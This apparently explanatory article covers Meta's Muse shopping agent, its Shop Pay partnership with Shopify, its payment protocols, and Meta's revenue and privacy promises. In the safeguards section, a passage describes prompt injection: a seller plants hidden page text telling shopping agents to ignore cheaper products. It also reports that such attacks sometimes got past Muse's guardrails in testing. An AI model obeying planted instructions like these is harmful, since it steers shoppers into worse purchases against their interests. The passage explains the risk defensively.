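# Meta's Muse assistant and Shopify checkout, September–October 2026

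## The announcements of September and October 2026

On 21 September 2026 the chief executives of Meta and Shopify announced that Muse, Meta's new AI agent, would be able to pay for goods at Shopify stores through Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person, such as placing an order, instead of only answering questions. Amazon had blocked Muse from its site the day before the announcement. Meta and Shopify had both mentioned Shop Pay when Muse launched on 8 September, but they gave different accounts of whether it was ready.

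### Muse, Shopify and Shop Pay

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced Muse in a post titled *Introducing Muse*. It described Muse as a "personal AI agent" that people instruct by message, either in its own app or in WhatsApp. Users can ask it to send an email, book a trip or get a bill lowered. Muse then opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates if necessary. It keeps working after the user closes the app and asks for approval before actions such as sending an email or buying something. It also stores what users tell it and uses those details later, for example to turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. The agent runs on a model named Muse Spark, which Meta called its most capable to date.

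Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a software-simulated computer in Meta's cloud. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that the user can watch the built-in browser at work and give the agent a name and an avatar. A second program on the same machine, which Meta calls the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. According to Meta, Muse can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them, and Meta's advertising systems do not receive the user's conversations. Meta also promised that a version due later in 2026 would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Meta would then be unable to read the machine's contents, which implies that it could read them at launch.

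Muse is free for ordinary use. Heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month, and Alexandr Wang of Meta told Axios that the paid plans help cover computing costs. Ingham (2026) reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by 9 November. That figure includes people who use the agent for any purpose, so it does not show how many have bought something with it.

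Shopify sells software to merchants, meaning businesses that sell through their own online stores. Merchants pay Shopify for the site, the checkout and related services but sell under their own names, so many shoppers will never notice that they are using Shopify's software. Amazon, by contrast, brings buyers to a single site that it controls. *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Shopify processed orders worth $119.1 billion from July to September 2026, up 29% on a year earlier, and had revenue of $3.7 billion.

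Shop Pay stores a shopper's card and address, so the shopper can pay at any other participating store without typing them in again.

### From the launch to the partnership

Meta released Muse on 8 September, in the US only, for iPhone, Android and the web. The launch post named Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe, as the only working payment method. Stripe announced that US consumers could connect their Link accounts to Muse and have it buy from businesses across the internet, including those that do not accept Link. In principle, Muse could therefore buy from a Shopify store on its first day without Shop Pay.

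Shopify announced the same day that it had added Meta to Agentic Storefronts, its service for showing and selling merchants' products in AI assistants. Purva (2026) described the arrangement a day later in *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*. When a user asks Muse to shop, it searches Shopify Catalog, a structured database of merchants' products. Merchants can let customers pay inside the assistant, which Shopify calls direct checkout, or send them to the store's website to pay. Shopify had switched the channel on by default, and Manic (2026) reported in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* that this one setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day.

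The press was describing Shopify as part of Muse's shopping system well before either chief executive posted anything. On 16 September, *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites* (Ehsan, 2026) said that Muse could place orders without the shopper visiting a merchant's site, and that Shopify was an intermediary in the transaction.

Amazon's block followed on 20 September. The company cited its terms of use and security risks.

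On 21 September Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, wrote on X that Shopify would partner with Muse "to enable agentic checkout with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores". In agentic checkout, an AI agent completes the purchase for the shopper. *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon* (Hutchinson, 2026) quoted the post and summarised a separate one by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said the partnership would make finding and paying for products easier in Muse. Shopify's shares rose 7.12% the next day and closed at $147.74, according to *Shopify Stock Up 15% This Week* (The Bull, 2026).

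On 1 October, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* that Muse would "soon" complete purchases at Shopify stores and would "ultimately" place orders as well as search for products.

### The conflicting accounts of Shop Pay

Meta said on 8 September that "Shop Pay is coming soon as another way to pay", and PPC Land reported the same in its coverage of the launch. Purva noticed that Shopify's statement of the same day differed, and wrote that it described purchases in the Muse app with Shop Pay as available. RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* describes Shopify's announcement in the same way, saying that Muse searches the catalogue and "supports purchases in the app with Shop Pay". Since both outlets understood Shopify in the same way, it is unlikely that one of them simply misread the statement.

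Meta's version is probably the accurate one for launch day. Meta runs the app in which the payment option would have to appear, and it had no obvious reason to play down a feature that already worked. Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, announced on 21 September, two weeks after the launch, that his company would partner with Muse "to enable" a form of checkout, which also suggests that shoppers were not yet using it. On this reading, Shopify's launch statement described the finished design, although only the merchants' settings were in place and the shopper's side was still to come.

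Alternatively, some users may have had Shop Pay early while Meta held back the general release. Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, reported on 22 September that neither company had given a timeline for making the checkout available "to all Muse users". That phrase would fit a gradual release, though it may not have been meant so precisely. The two Shopify announcements may also have concerned different things. Direct checkout, as Shopify documented it in early September, covered only eligible stores and certain kinds of product, whereas Lütke promised "all Shopify stores". If he meant that literally, the September partnership extended a narrower service, and Shopify could have been right about the narrower one on 8 September. This would still not explain why Meta said "coming soon".

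Later coverage did not settle whether the feature was live. Hutchinson and Albu, reporting the partnership on 22 September, wrote that Muse users "will be able to" buy this way. A day later Holloway (2026), in *Shopify shares jump 8% as Meta's Muse AI agent adds Shop Pay*, treated the feature as already added, and The Bull wrote that the arrangement "allows" Muse users to complete purchases. Both articles are about a share price and were written within two days of the announcement, so they are good evidence of what excited investors but rather poor evidence that the payment method had gone live. Kitson's "soon" comes from the latest of these reports, but that article credits the Dutch trade publication Emerce and may only repeat what the companies had said ten days earlier.

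### Whether Shop Pay works in Muse now

As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether Muse users can pay with Shop Pay. There is no confirmed start date, and the evidence from October and November fits either answer.

Shopify's third-quarter results, published on 3 November, would barely reflect even a successful launch, because the quarter ended on 30 September, nine days after Lütke's post. The company reported that orders arriving from AI searches had grown 3.3 times in a year, from a base it called small and, as Rijo notes, did not quantify. PYMNTS's *Shopify Revenue Jumps 32% as Agent-Driven Commerce Surges* (2026) connected the company's rising revenue with consumers who use AI agents to evaluate and buy products. But an agent need not have paid for an order that came from an AI search, since a shopper may find a jacket through an assistant, follow the link and pay on the merchant's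 own site. According to Purva, Shopify's channel reports for merchants combine such sales with those completed by direct checkout.

When Shopify released its results, its president, Harley Finkelstein, said the company was continuing "to build commerce into every surface, every agent". His statement describes Shopify's strategy but does not specify which payment methods Muse users will see at checkout.

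If Shop Pay is working, Shopify's documentation from September gives some idea of who could use it. Direct checkout through Meta was then open only to US customers, buying from merchants who sold to the US and met Shopify's eligibility requirements. It excluded subscriptions, bundles, customisable products and products sold only to other businesses. Shopify may have relaxed these limits since, but they were much narrower than "all Shopify stores" and would have excluded the Canadian users Muse had gained by November.

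The uncertainty is about Shop Pay. Since 8 September, US shoppers with a Link account have had another way to buy from Shopify stores through Muse, so a report of such a purchase would not prove that the partnership had gone live. One would also need to know how the shopper paid.

### The launch in the United Kingdom

Meta brought Muse to the UK on 24 November for people aged 18 and over. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reports that it can be used on iPhone, Android, the web and WhatsApp, as in the US, and that it supports local retailers and travel services. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026) lists Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet among the companies connected from the first day, and notes that the launch came just before Black Friday and the Christmas season.

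Before the release, Meta revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The CMA did not say which clauses had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the revisions affected purchases. The CMA will continue to supervise the product, and Meta separately made the data protection regulator a voluntary commitment on monitoring.

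Whether British users can pay with Shop Pay is also unconfirmed, and the September documents give more reason to doubt it. Shopify had restricted direct checkout through Meta to US customers. Extending it to Britain would have required both a change to that rule and the general release Meta had promised. Stripe's launch announcement for Link was also addressed to US consumers. Muse does handle purchases in the UK, since Meta says the assistant asks for approval before making one, but the payment methods announced for the US in September may not be available there.

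### Which terms the companies published

Most of the public terms concern merchants. Shopify charges no additional selling fee on direct checkout through Meta, though its standard payment-processing fees apply. A merchant can turn off direct checkout and keep its products in the catalogue, and Muse users then pay on the merchant's website.

Under Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service*, a participating merchant accepts the separate terms of every AI channel enabled for its store. Meta's terms are an "Addendum to the Meta Seller Agreement for Shopify Merchants", listed alongside equivalent documents for Google and Microsoft Copilot. The addendum's title mentions Meta but not Muse. Shopify announced its Meta channel on 8 September, thirteen days before the two chief executives announced the Shop Pay partnership.

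Meta and Shopify have not disclosed the terms of their agreement. Shopify's promise to merchants covers only what Shopify charges them, and it is not public whether Meta takes a share of each sale or whether Shopify pays for its place in the agent. Ehsan, who noted on 16 September that the terms were undisclosed, thought they would determine whether merchants gained from the arrangement or slowly lost power. The announcement five days later did not include them. Albu found that neither company had disclosed the financial terms, and Holloway, writing about the rise in Shopify's shares, also described the structure of the deal as undisclosed.

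## How Muse finds a product and pays for it

The purchase process is better documented than the deal behind it. Shopify and Stripe publish detailed developer instructions that explain fairly well how an agent buys something. Suppose a shopper messages Muse asking for running shoes under $100. Muse has to find a pair, get the shopper's approval and pay the store.

Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur, inspected the Muse app's code and posted the most detailed account of its own shopping software on LinkedIn about three hours after the launch. According to PPC Land, he found two ways of looking for products and three ways of paying. The code shows what Meta had built by 8 September, but not which methods Muse uses most or whether all of them were already working.

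### Searching for the shoes

Muse can look for shoes the way a person would, by opening stores' websites in its browser and reading the pages. Kaziukėnas described this as slow and fragile, though it works almost anywhere. Retailers design their pages for people, and a price or size may appear only after several clicks, so an agent has many chances to misread something.

Muse can also search Shopify Catalog, where each product has separate fields for its title, description, options, images, price and availability. This lets an agent check the price against the shopper's $100 limit without interpreting a web page. Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* puts the catalogue at hundreds of millions of listings, and Shopify's *AI commerce at scale* adds that brands can now join without a Shopify store. Kaziukėnas called this route exact and universal. "Exact" is fair, but "universal" goes too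 far, because a pair that its maker sells only through Amazon would not be in the catalogue.

As Purva noted, AI channels can reorder Shopify's ranked catalogue results using their own logic, so Meta can influence which shoes the shopper sees first. Shopify also offers agents personalised results for shoppers who sign in with their Shop account, which is also used for Shop Pay.

### Three ways of paying

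Once the shopper has chosen a product, how Muse pays depends on the store's software. Kaziukėnas found a browser mode, a Shopify mode and a Stripe Link mode, and concluded that Muse uses a more direct connection where the store supports one. The app shows an Allow or Deny choice before using any of these modes. A shopper who declines all three can pay on the store's website.

The modes in this list overlap. Link is both a type of connection and a source of money, and it can supply the card number that Muse types into a store's form in browser mode.

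### Browser mode

In browser mode, Muse opens the store's ordinary checkout page and fills in the shopper's name, address and card number. The store needs no special software. It receives the same details it would from any other customer, and its payment processor charges the card as usual.

According to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, Meta stores the shopper's card details in encrypted form and gives Muse surrogate tokens in their place, to keep the card number from the agent. The real number still has to reach the checkout form, so if the shopper uses an everyday card, the store's checkout receives that card's number just as it would if the shopper had typed it in.

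A redesigned form or a pop-up over the payment button could stop the purchase. The store may also block the agent. Brent Peterson, who writes about agentic commerce, commented under Kaziukėnas's post that an agent typing in card details "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". Kaziukėnas expected most website operators to block agents that browse.

That prediction may be too pessimistic for Shopify stores. In *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, CartAI wrote that it was completing Shopify orders through a browser and that this was "working fine". CartAI sells checkout software for agents, so it has an interest in saying so, but it was asking Shopify for a better connection at the time and had little reason to hide problems with the browser method.

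### Link's two payment routes

Before Muse buys a product with Link, the shopper approves the total in the chat. Muse then pays with the shopper's preferred saved payment method if the store accepts Link, as Stripe says more than 1 million businesses do. For any other store, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

According to Stripe, Link issues a single-use card number for purchases at stores that do not accept Link, so those stores never see the shopper's own card. Some coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), simplified this and reported that Link issues a single-use number for every purchase. Stripe also says that Muse does not see the underlying payment details, whether or not the store accepts Link.

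Stripe's *Search products and complete payments with Universal Commerce Protocol* is a general guide for developers on how an agent can buy through Link. Meta has not said whether Muse follows it. In the guide's example, the agent searches for "running shoes" and gets back a pair of New Balance sneakers, in stock at $155, with a code for the seller.

When the agent has found a suitable pair, it sends the seller the product number, the quantity and the shopper's name and address. The seller replies with the delivery options, tax and final total. The agent then sends Link a "spend request" listing the seller, the amount and a description of the purchase. If the shopper approves, Link returns a payment token, a code that lets the agent pay without having the card number. The agent passes the token to the seller's checkout and receives the order details and a tracking address.

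Stripe tells developers to store the token where the AI model cannot read it, so that the model cannot repeat it in a conversation. It also tells them to stop the purchase if the seller's total differs from what the shopper expects. This check matters for a request like "under $100" because shipping and tax can push a $95 pair over the limit. In a test that CartAI posted on Shopify's forum, a $12.99 item came to $20.54 after the store added $5.99 for shipping and $1.56 in tax.

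A Link purchase can fail if the shopper denies the request or lets it expire. Since the virtual card covers only the approved purchase, a price rise after approval would presumably also stop the payment.

### Link's purchase protections

Meta says Muse is the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. For eligible purchases, these protections include free cover for lost or damaged items, compensation for price drops, free returns and a "return guarantee". Meta presents them as a feature of Link, so they may not apply to purchases made with Shop Pay.

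The limits for US shoppers are unclear. PPC Land reported that Link's help page capped each claim at £500 for damage, loss or theft, £250 for no-fee returns, £500 for price drops and £1,000 under a "refund guarantee". The amounts were in pounds although Muse had launched only in the US, and the page had a banner marking the feature as unavailable in the reader's region. The insurer Cover Genius decides whether a claim is eligible. A $100 pair of shoes would fall well below all of these caps, so the eligibility rules would matter more to this shopper than the amounts.

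### Shop Pay through the Universal Commerce Protocol

Kaziukėnas thought Shopify mode was "most likely" Shop Pay running over the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard from Google and Shopify that lets agents and stores exchange product, cart and payment data. He is probably right, although neither Meta nor Shopify has confirmed this for Muse, and Meta's launch post does not mention UCP. Shopify's instructions for accepting Shop Pay through agents rely on UCP throughout. Months before Muse appeared, The Paypers' *Shopify launches agentic storefronts across major AI platforms* reported that Shopify expected UCP to power checkout "within certain Meta experiences". It is still unconfirmed whether shoppers can use this route yet.

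A UCP purchase begins with the agent and the store checking what each supports. The store publishes a profile at a standard web address, listing its UCP version and the functions it offers, such as checkout. The agent also has a profile and, as Shopify explains, the store compares the two and keeps the functions they share.

After searching the catalogue, the agent puts the shoes in a cart, where the shopper can change the size or quantity. It then turns the cart into a checkout session, a record of the order that the store updates as details arrive. The session is "incomplete" until it has everything the store needs, such as a delivery address, and then becomes "ready for complete". The store lists the payment methods it will accept for this order.

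Under Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification*, the agent sends the store a Shop Token instead of a card number. The store exchanges this code with Shop Pay for payment. An agent can get a token by showing a Shop Pay window inside its own app. The shopper confirms the purchase there, and Shopify issues a token that works once. Before the store charges the shopper, Shop Pay checks that the currency, delivery address, total and payment method match what the shopper confirmed, and refuses the payment if they do not.

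The shopper can instead link a Shop account to the agent in advance. According to Shopify's *Create a buyer-linked token*, the shopper signs in and approves the agent's access. The agent then receives a grant that expires after 60 seconds and exchanges it for a token that identifies the shopper for 60 minutes. When the agent opens a checkout, it can see the shopper's saved payment methods, including each card's brand, expiry date and last four digits, but not the full number.

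Shopify also lets a linked shopper give an agent a monthly budget, which the agent can spend without asking again. Muse asks before each purchase, so Meta would have to change that rule to use the budget. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* is also stricter than the budget feature, because it requires the user to complete the checkout by hand in a trusted interface unless the AP2 Mandates extension is in use.

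If the payment succeeds, the store marks the checkout "completed" and returns an order. Muse can then give the shopper a confirmation. The store remains the seller of record, which means it is legally responsible for the sale. Shopify can send the agent updates about delivery, refunds and cancellations.

The shopper's bank may interrupt checkout with an extra identity check, which the shopper has to open a page to complete. A store may also stop accepting Shop Pay partway through, because eligibility depends on the shopper's country, the currency and the contents of the cart. If the connection drops during payment, the agent can try again with the same reference number, which prevents a second charge.

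### The permission an agent needs

Anyone can read the UCP standard and build software for it, but completing a purchase is much more restricted. According to Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting*, an anonymous agent can search products and build a cart, and an agent that signs its requests cryptographically can also create a checkout. To complete a checkout, an agent needs credentials from Shopify and specific permission to make purchases. Otherwise the shopper has to pay on the store's own page.

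Developers have found this permission hard to get. CartAI's $20.54 test order reached "ready for complete", but when the company submitted the payment, Shopify responded that the buyer needed to be involved. Another developer described a similar refusal in *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, and had compared several stores' profiles but found nothing to show which stores would let an agent complete a purchase. A third reported in *Looking for Shop Pay delegated payment client_id for UCP* that Shopify had not yet opened self-service registration for one type of Shop Pay access.

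Manil Uppal, who works on shopping tools for agents, called the arrangement a double opt-in because Shopify and then the merchant's own system must approve the agent. He thinks this reserves access for the largest platforms. The forum posts support his view, but they come from developers who were having trouble, and those who got permission had less reason to post. Meta presumably does not have to apply through a forum because it is Shopify's partner.

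Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent* recommends an easier option, Shop MCP, which handles search, carts and payment for the agent. If the shopper signs in with Shop, the agent can complete a purchase once they have confirmed the total and chosen a payment method. It is not public whether Muse uses Shop MCP or connects to UCP directly.

Another Shopify rule could affect purchases that Muse prepares in the background. An agent with full credentials must send the shopper's IP address whenever it contacts a store's cart or checkout, and Shopify rejects the request if no shopper is present. Catalogue searches are exempt. Muse could therefore look for shoes overnight, but it might have to wait for the shopper to return before preparing the order.

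### Who controls UCP and how widely stores use it

Google introduced UCP on 11 January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined its Tech Council, which steers the standard, on 24 April. Amazon therefore helps govern a standard for agentic shopping even though it has blocked Muse from its site. The code has a free licence, but PPC Land describes Google as its dominant contributor, so Google probably has more influence over the standard than the list of members suggests.

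The standard's January release covered checkout, payment and orders, according to Handa's Google presentation, *Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026). The April release added product catalogues, carts and account linking, and the August release added loyalty schemes and local delivery or collection. By autumn, more than 112 people had contributed to the code.

It is unclear how many stores use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). In May, the software company Originality.ai scanned more than three million websites and found 26 with public UCP files. Google's newer figures cover contributors and code changes, not stores. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* names large retailers that were due to offer UCP checkout features, including Nike, Sephora, Target and Walmart, but gives no total.

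The May figure is almost certainly too low for today. Shopify says it automatically advertises UCP payment methods, including Shop Pay, on behalf of its merchants. If it does this across its stores, the number must be far higher than 26. The scan may have missed Shopify's stores, or Shopify may have added many of them afterwards. Even an up-to-date count would not show how many stores Muse can buy from this way, because a store can publish UCP information and still refuse to let a particular agent complete a purchase, as the developers on Shopify's forum discovered.

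### Meta's safeguards

Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the agent's software runs "in its own isolated cell" within the user's virtual machine and cannot override the Sentinel, the program that checks what Muse sends out.

When Muse tries to submit an order for the shoes, the Sentinel looks for a rule that covers the action and can allow it, block it or ask the user. Users can limit a permission to a particular service, task, transaction or period, according to Axios. For a purchase, the user sees a card with buttons to accept or reject it. Meta chose fixed buttons because it did not want to rely on conversation alone for these decisions. Users can also open a log of what Muse has done and the permissions they have given it.

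Muse can browse without asking for approval, but it stops to ask before actions that are hard to undo. Meta limits these requests because, its executives told Axios, people who receive too many start approving them by reflex. This seems sensible, but a request protects shoppers only if they read it. Someone who sees a total of $94 and taps accept may not notice that Muse has picked the wrong size.

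A more serious problem is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page and the AI model follows them as if they came from the user. A dishonest seller could, for example, plant text telling shopping agents to ignore cheaper shoes. Mathrubhumi reported that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch. Keeping card details away from the agent makes a successful attack less likely to expose them, but does much less to stop a bad recommendation. The Sentinel checks whether Muse has permission to act, and an order for overpriced shoes from a real store could look normal, so the shopper would have to catch it.

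Meta's launch post only implied that the company could read what is on a user's virtual machine. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton, another vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, confirmed to Wired that Meta can do this but said company policy forbids it.

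## Why Meta wants its assistant to complete purchases

In its launch post, Meta promised an agent that "doesn't just answer questions, it actually does the work". An assistant that finds running shoes but leaves the shopper to type in an address and card number does only part of that work. Meta also stands to earn money from completed purchases. On 21 October, while discussing the company's third-quarter results, Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

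### Meta's case for finishing the task

Buying shoes is like many of the errands Meta suggests for Muse, in which the agent deals with a business for the user. According to PPC Land, Meta has published the first line of the agent's standing instructions: "Your purpose is to make your user's life better." Since Muse asks before each purchase, Meta can argue that the user has judged the purchase worthwhile and that the agent only saves them the typing.

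This is a reasonable argument about convenience, but a shopper's approval is weak evidence that the purchase was a good one. Someone who accepts a $94 pair of shoes has seen the pair Muse chose and perhaps none of the alternatives. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, warned in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" can mislead people into thinking the software has a duty to work in their best interest. Meta has instructed Muse to work in users' best interest, but that is not the same as Meta owing them a duty to do so.

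Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the October call that she expects agents to stop working through websites as a person would and to deal directly with software run by businesses. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta is developing a standard for this, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including Shopify and Walmart. A shoe shop's agent might answer Muse's question about sizing and then take the order. If Muse had to send the shopper to a web page to pay, much of the benefit would disappear.

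According to an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of his remarks in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that billions of Muse agents working together could do more for people and businesses than separate assistants could. He said Meta should therefore build this network quickly, which helps explain why it offers most of the service for free.

### How Meta earned money from shopping before Muse

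For most of its history, Meta has made money from shopping by selling advertisements. A shoe company pays to show its product on Instagram, and a person who taps the ad goes to the company's own site and pays there. The company keeps the proceeds, and Meta usually earns money from the ad whether or not the person buys.

Meta later tried moving the checkout into its own apps. It introduced checkout on Instagram in the US in 2019, and in 2020 it opened Facebook Shops, where merchants could display their products inside Facebook and Instagram. When a merchant used the built-in checkout, the shopper paid without leaving the app, the merchant sent the goods, and Meta charged the merchant a standard selling fee of 5% of the order, which it waived for a time during the pandemic. Other Shops sent the shopper to the merchant's website, and Meta took no percentage of those sales.

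Over the next few years Meta pushed US merchants towards its own checkout, but in 2025 it began sending shoppers back to merchants' websites to pay. Meta had therefore largely given up taking a cut of sales about a year before it launched Muse.

Meta returned to shopping in 2026, this time with AI. TechCrunch's *Zuckerberg teases agentic commerce tools and major AI rollout in 2026* quoted Zuckerberg promising "agentic shopping tools" to help people find suitable products from businesses in Meta's catalogue. He did not mention payment in the quoted remarks.

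In March, at the retail conference Shoptalk, Meta presented a checkout button that shoppers would tap once to complete a purchase on Facebook or Instagram. Choudhary, in *Meta introduces new shopping upgrades under AI model Muse Spark*, described the aim as letting people shop without leaving Meta's apps. Choudhary mentioned no fee, but Meta could profit without one because advertisers will pay more for ads that lead to a quick purchase.

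In April, Meta added shopping features to its Meta AI app with the release of Muse Spark. The assistant could suggest outfits, help furnish a room or propose presents, drawing on posts by brands and creators. Tom's Guide's *I tried Muse Spark* called this "Shopping Mode". It recommended products but left the buying to the shopper. If Meta earned anything from a recommendation, it did so indirectly, by keeping people in its apps or making its ads more useful.

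Muse can complete the checkout once the shopper approves, even at a store that has never opened a Facebook Shop. The earlier built-in checkout required merchants to list their goods with Meta and accept payment through its system, whereas Muse can use a merchant's existing checkout. Meta can therefore offer far more products than it could in Shops, although it still needs merchants' cooperation if it wants them to pay Meta for the sales.

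### Subscriptions and commissions

Muse's first source of income is its paid plans, which cost $20 and $100 a month and bring in $240 and $1,200 a year from each subscriber. But Wang said at launch that the free version should be enough for the "vast majority" of people. He also told Axios that Muse had no advertising and that Meta was "exploring" ways to earn money from commerce.

By 21 October Meta had moved from exploring a fee to planning one. According to 东方财富网's translation of his remarks, Zuckerberg described commerce tools that would earn Meta a commission on transactions, paid by merchants. He also expected business owners and companies to pay for subscriptions if they used Muse for work. Consumers would keep the free version unless they wanted the most advanced models or a lot of computing time.

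Meta has not announced the commission rate, the starting date or which sales will count. Which sales count will matter to merchants, because a shopper might ask Muse to compare shoes, then follow a link and pay on the store's own site. The store could reasonably argue that the sale came from its own page. It would have much less reason to dispute Muse's role if Muse placed the order. A commission therefore gives Meta a reason to prefer a completed purchase over a recommendation, even when the shopper would be happy with either.

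By a rough estimate, the plan would need each user to spend thousands of dollars a year through Muse. Zuckerberg said Meta's apps already earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user, and that he expects Muse to earn more. He put the average purchase through Muse at over $200. If Meta charged 5%, as it once did in Shops, it would earn $10 on a $200 order, so a user would have to place 30 such orders a year, worth $6,000, to generate $300. At 2%, the same user would have to spend $15,000. Some households spend that much online, but few are likely to let an agent handle all of it soon.

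The target may be easier to reach than this suggests. In 东方财富网's translation, Zuckerberg added that the revenue figure covers what Muse users generate across all of Meta's apps. His forecast may therefore include revenue from the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, as well as commissions and subscriptions.

Muse also has to cover its own costs. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026) noted that the agent costs more to run than a chatbot and that Meta expects most people to use it free, so the money has to come from subscribers and from merchant commissions that "few have tested". Zuckerberg acknowledged that Muse uses a lot of computing power for now, but he expected to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year and thought it could become highly profitable within several years.

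Meta can afford to wait for a new source of revenue, but waiting is expensive. Its capital spending, which covers data centres and equipment for the whole company, was almost $35 billion in the third quarter. Its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was negative $2.1 billion. These figures give little indication of what Muse alone costs, but they show why investors would want to hear about new revenue.

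Although Muse has no ads, commissions could still affect what it recommends. Suppose two shops sell the same shoes for the same price and only one pays Meta a fee. Meta would earn more if Muse chose that shop, and the shopper might never notice. Osmonbekov observed that delegated shopping gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover. Muse also makes unrequested suggestions, so Meta could profit by prompting purchases as well as by steering them. There is no evidence that Meta ranks products in this way, and it may decide that users would abandon an assistant they suspected of doing so.

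### What Meta promised about advertising

At launch, Meta promised that Muse would not share users' conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with the company's advertising systems. Fried (2026) observed in *Meta's new motto* that making privacy central to Muse is a major shift for a business that has depended on extensive use of customer data.

Meta treats its other AI products differently. Visualping's *Meta Publishes Upcoming Update to Privacy Policy to Use AI Interactions* (2025) recorded a notice that Meta would use people's interactions with its AIs to personalise their ads from 16 December 2025. Someone who asks the Meta AI chatbot about running shoes may therefore see shoe ads afterwards, but Meta has promised that asking Muse the same question will not have that effect. Users could easily confuse the two assistants, since Meta runs both and has used the Muse name for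 the model behind each.

Meta's general *Privacy Policy* allows the company to combine information from different products and to use the information it collects to personalise ads. The promise about Muse restricts only one use of two kinds of data, and leaves Meta free to use them for other purposes.

One such purpose is training AI models, for which Meta can use what people ask its models unless they opt out. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported another use, based on internal instructions the magazine had reviewed. The instructions directed Muse to map its users and their contacts, including people who do not use Muse, and to share anonymised insights across its system. Neither practice would break the advertising promise, but both might surprise a user who had heard only that Muse was "private".

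*Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Meta's privacy disclosures list 31 types of data for Muse. The ranking came from Surfshark, which sells privacy software. An agent that reads email and books travel has to handle more kinds of information than a simple chatbot, so the count is poor evidence about advertising, though it gives an idea of how much Meta would have to keep separate.

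Zuckerberg made the more important qualification in October. While listing the ways Muse could make money, he said users would also be able to connect it to Meta's other apps to improve the personalisation of content and ads, according to 东方财富网's translation. The translation may be imprecise, and it is unclear exactly what information would pass between the products. If the translation is right, the separation is a default that users can switch off, and Meta expects to benefit when they do.

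### Order data

When Muse buys a pair of shoes, the purchase appears in the conversation, the store's order records and the payment company's transaction records. Meta, as the sales channel, may also hold its own record. The launch promise mentions conversations and data on the virtual machine but not these other records.

If Meta charges merchants a commission, it will almost certainly need to know at least which store made each sale and for how much, and probably whether the shopper returned the goods. It could keep those details in a billing system that its advertising staff and software cannot use, but it has not publicly promised to do so.

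Advertising systems can also receive purchase data from the merchant. Many online stores run Meta's tracking code on their websites or send Meta lists of their sales to learn which ads led to a purchase. These stores could report an order placed by Muse as they report any other. Meta might then show the shopper ads for running socks without reading the conversation, and it would still have kept its promise as written.

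Order data reveals less than a conversation does. It shows that someone bought running shoes for $94, but not the knee injury they mentioned or the pairs they rejected. Still, advertisers already value purchase records highly, so shoppers who care about keeping their data separate would want to know how Meta treats both orders and conversations.

### The pressure to use Muse data for ads

Advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $63.1 billion in the third, when it made up nearly 98% of the company's $64.6 billion revenue. Meta has promised to keep this business away from Muse. PPC Land argued that the promise, taken at face value, prevents Meta from using the richest information about purchase intentions it has ever collected for advertising, and questioned whether the promise would last.

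Advertisers would want the data because a Muse user may state the size, the budget and the date of the race, while Meta's systems usually have to infer from someone's behaviour that they might need running shoes at all. At the start of the year, Zuckerberg said that much of an agent's value comes from "the unique context that they can see". He was talking about serving users better, but the same context would make advertising more precise.

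Meta's December 2025 policy change also supports the sceptics. Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that it would start using AI interactions for ads, and the policy took effect eleven weeks later. Meta did not have to withdraw a promise like the one it made about Muse, but the change shows how quickly it can alter its rules for conversations that people may have regarded as private.

Meta's best reply is that it plans to make money from Muse through commissions and subscriptions. Both depend on people trusting the agent with their email and their cards, and Meta could lose that trust by using their data to make its ads slightly better. Meta also has no urgent need for the data, since its ad revenue grew 26% in the third quarter. Breaking a specific public promise about personal data would also invite action from regulators.

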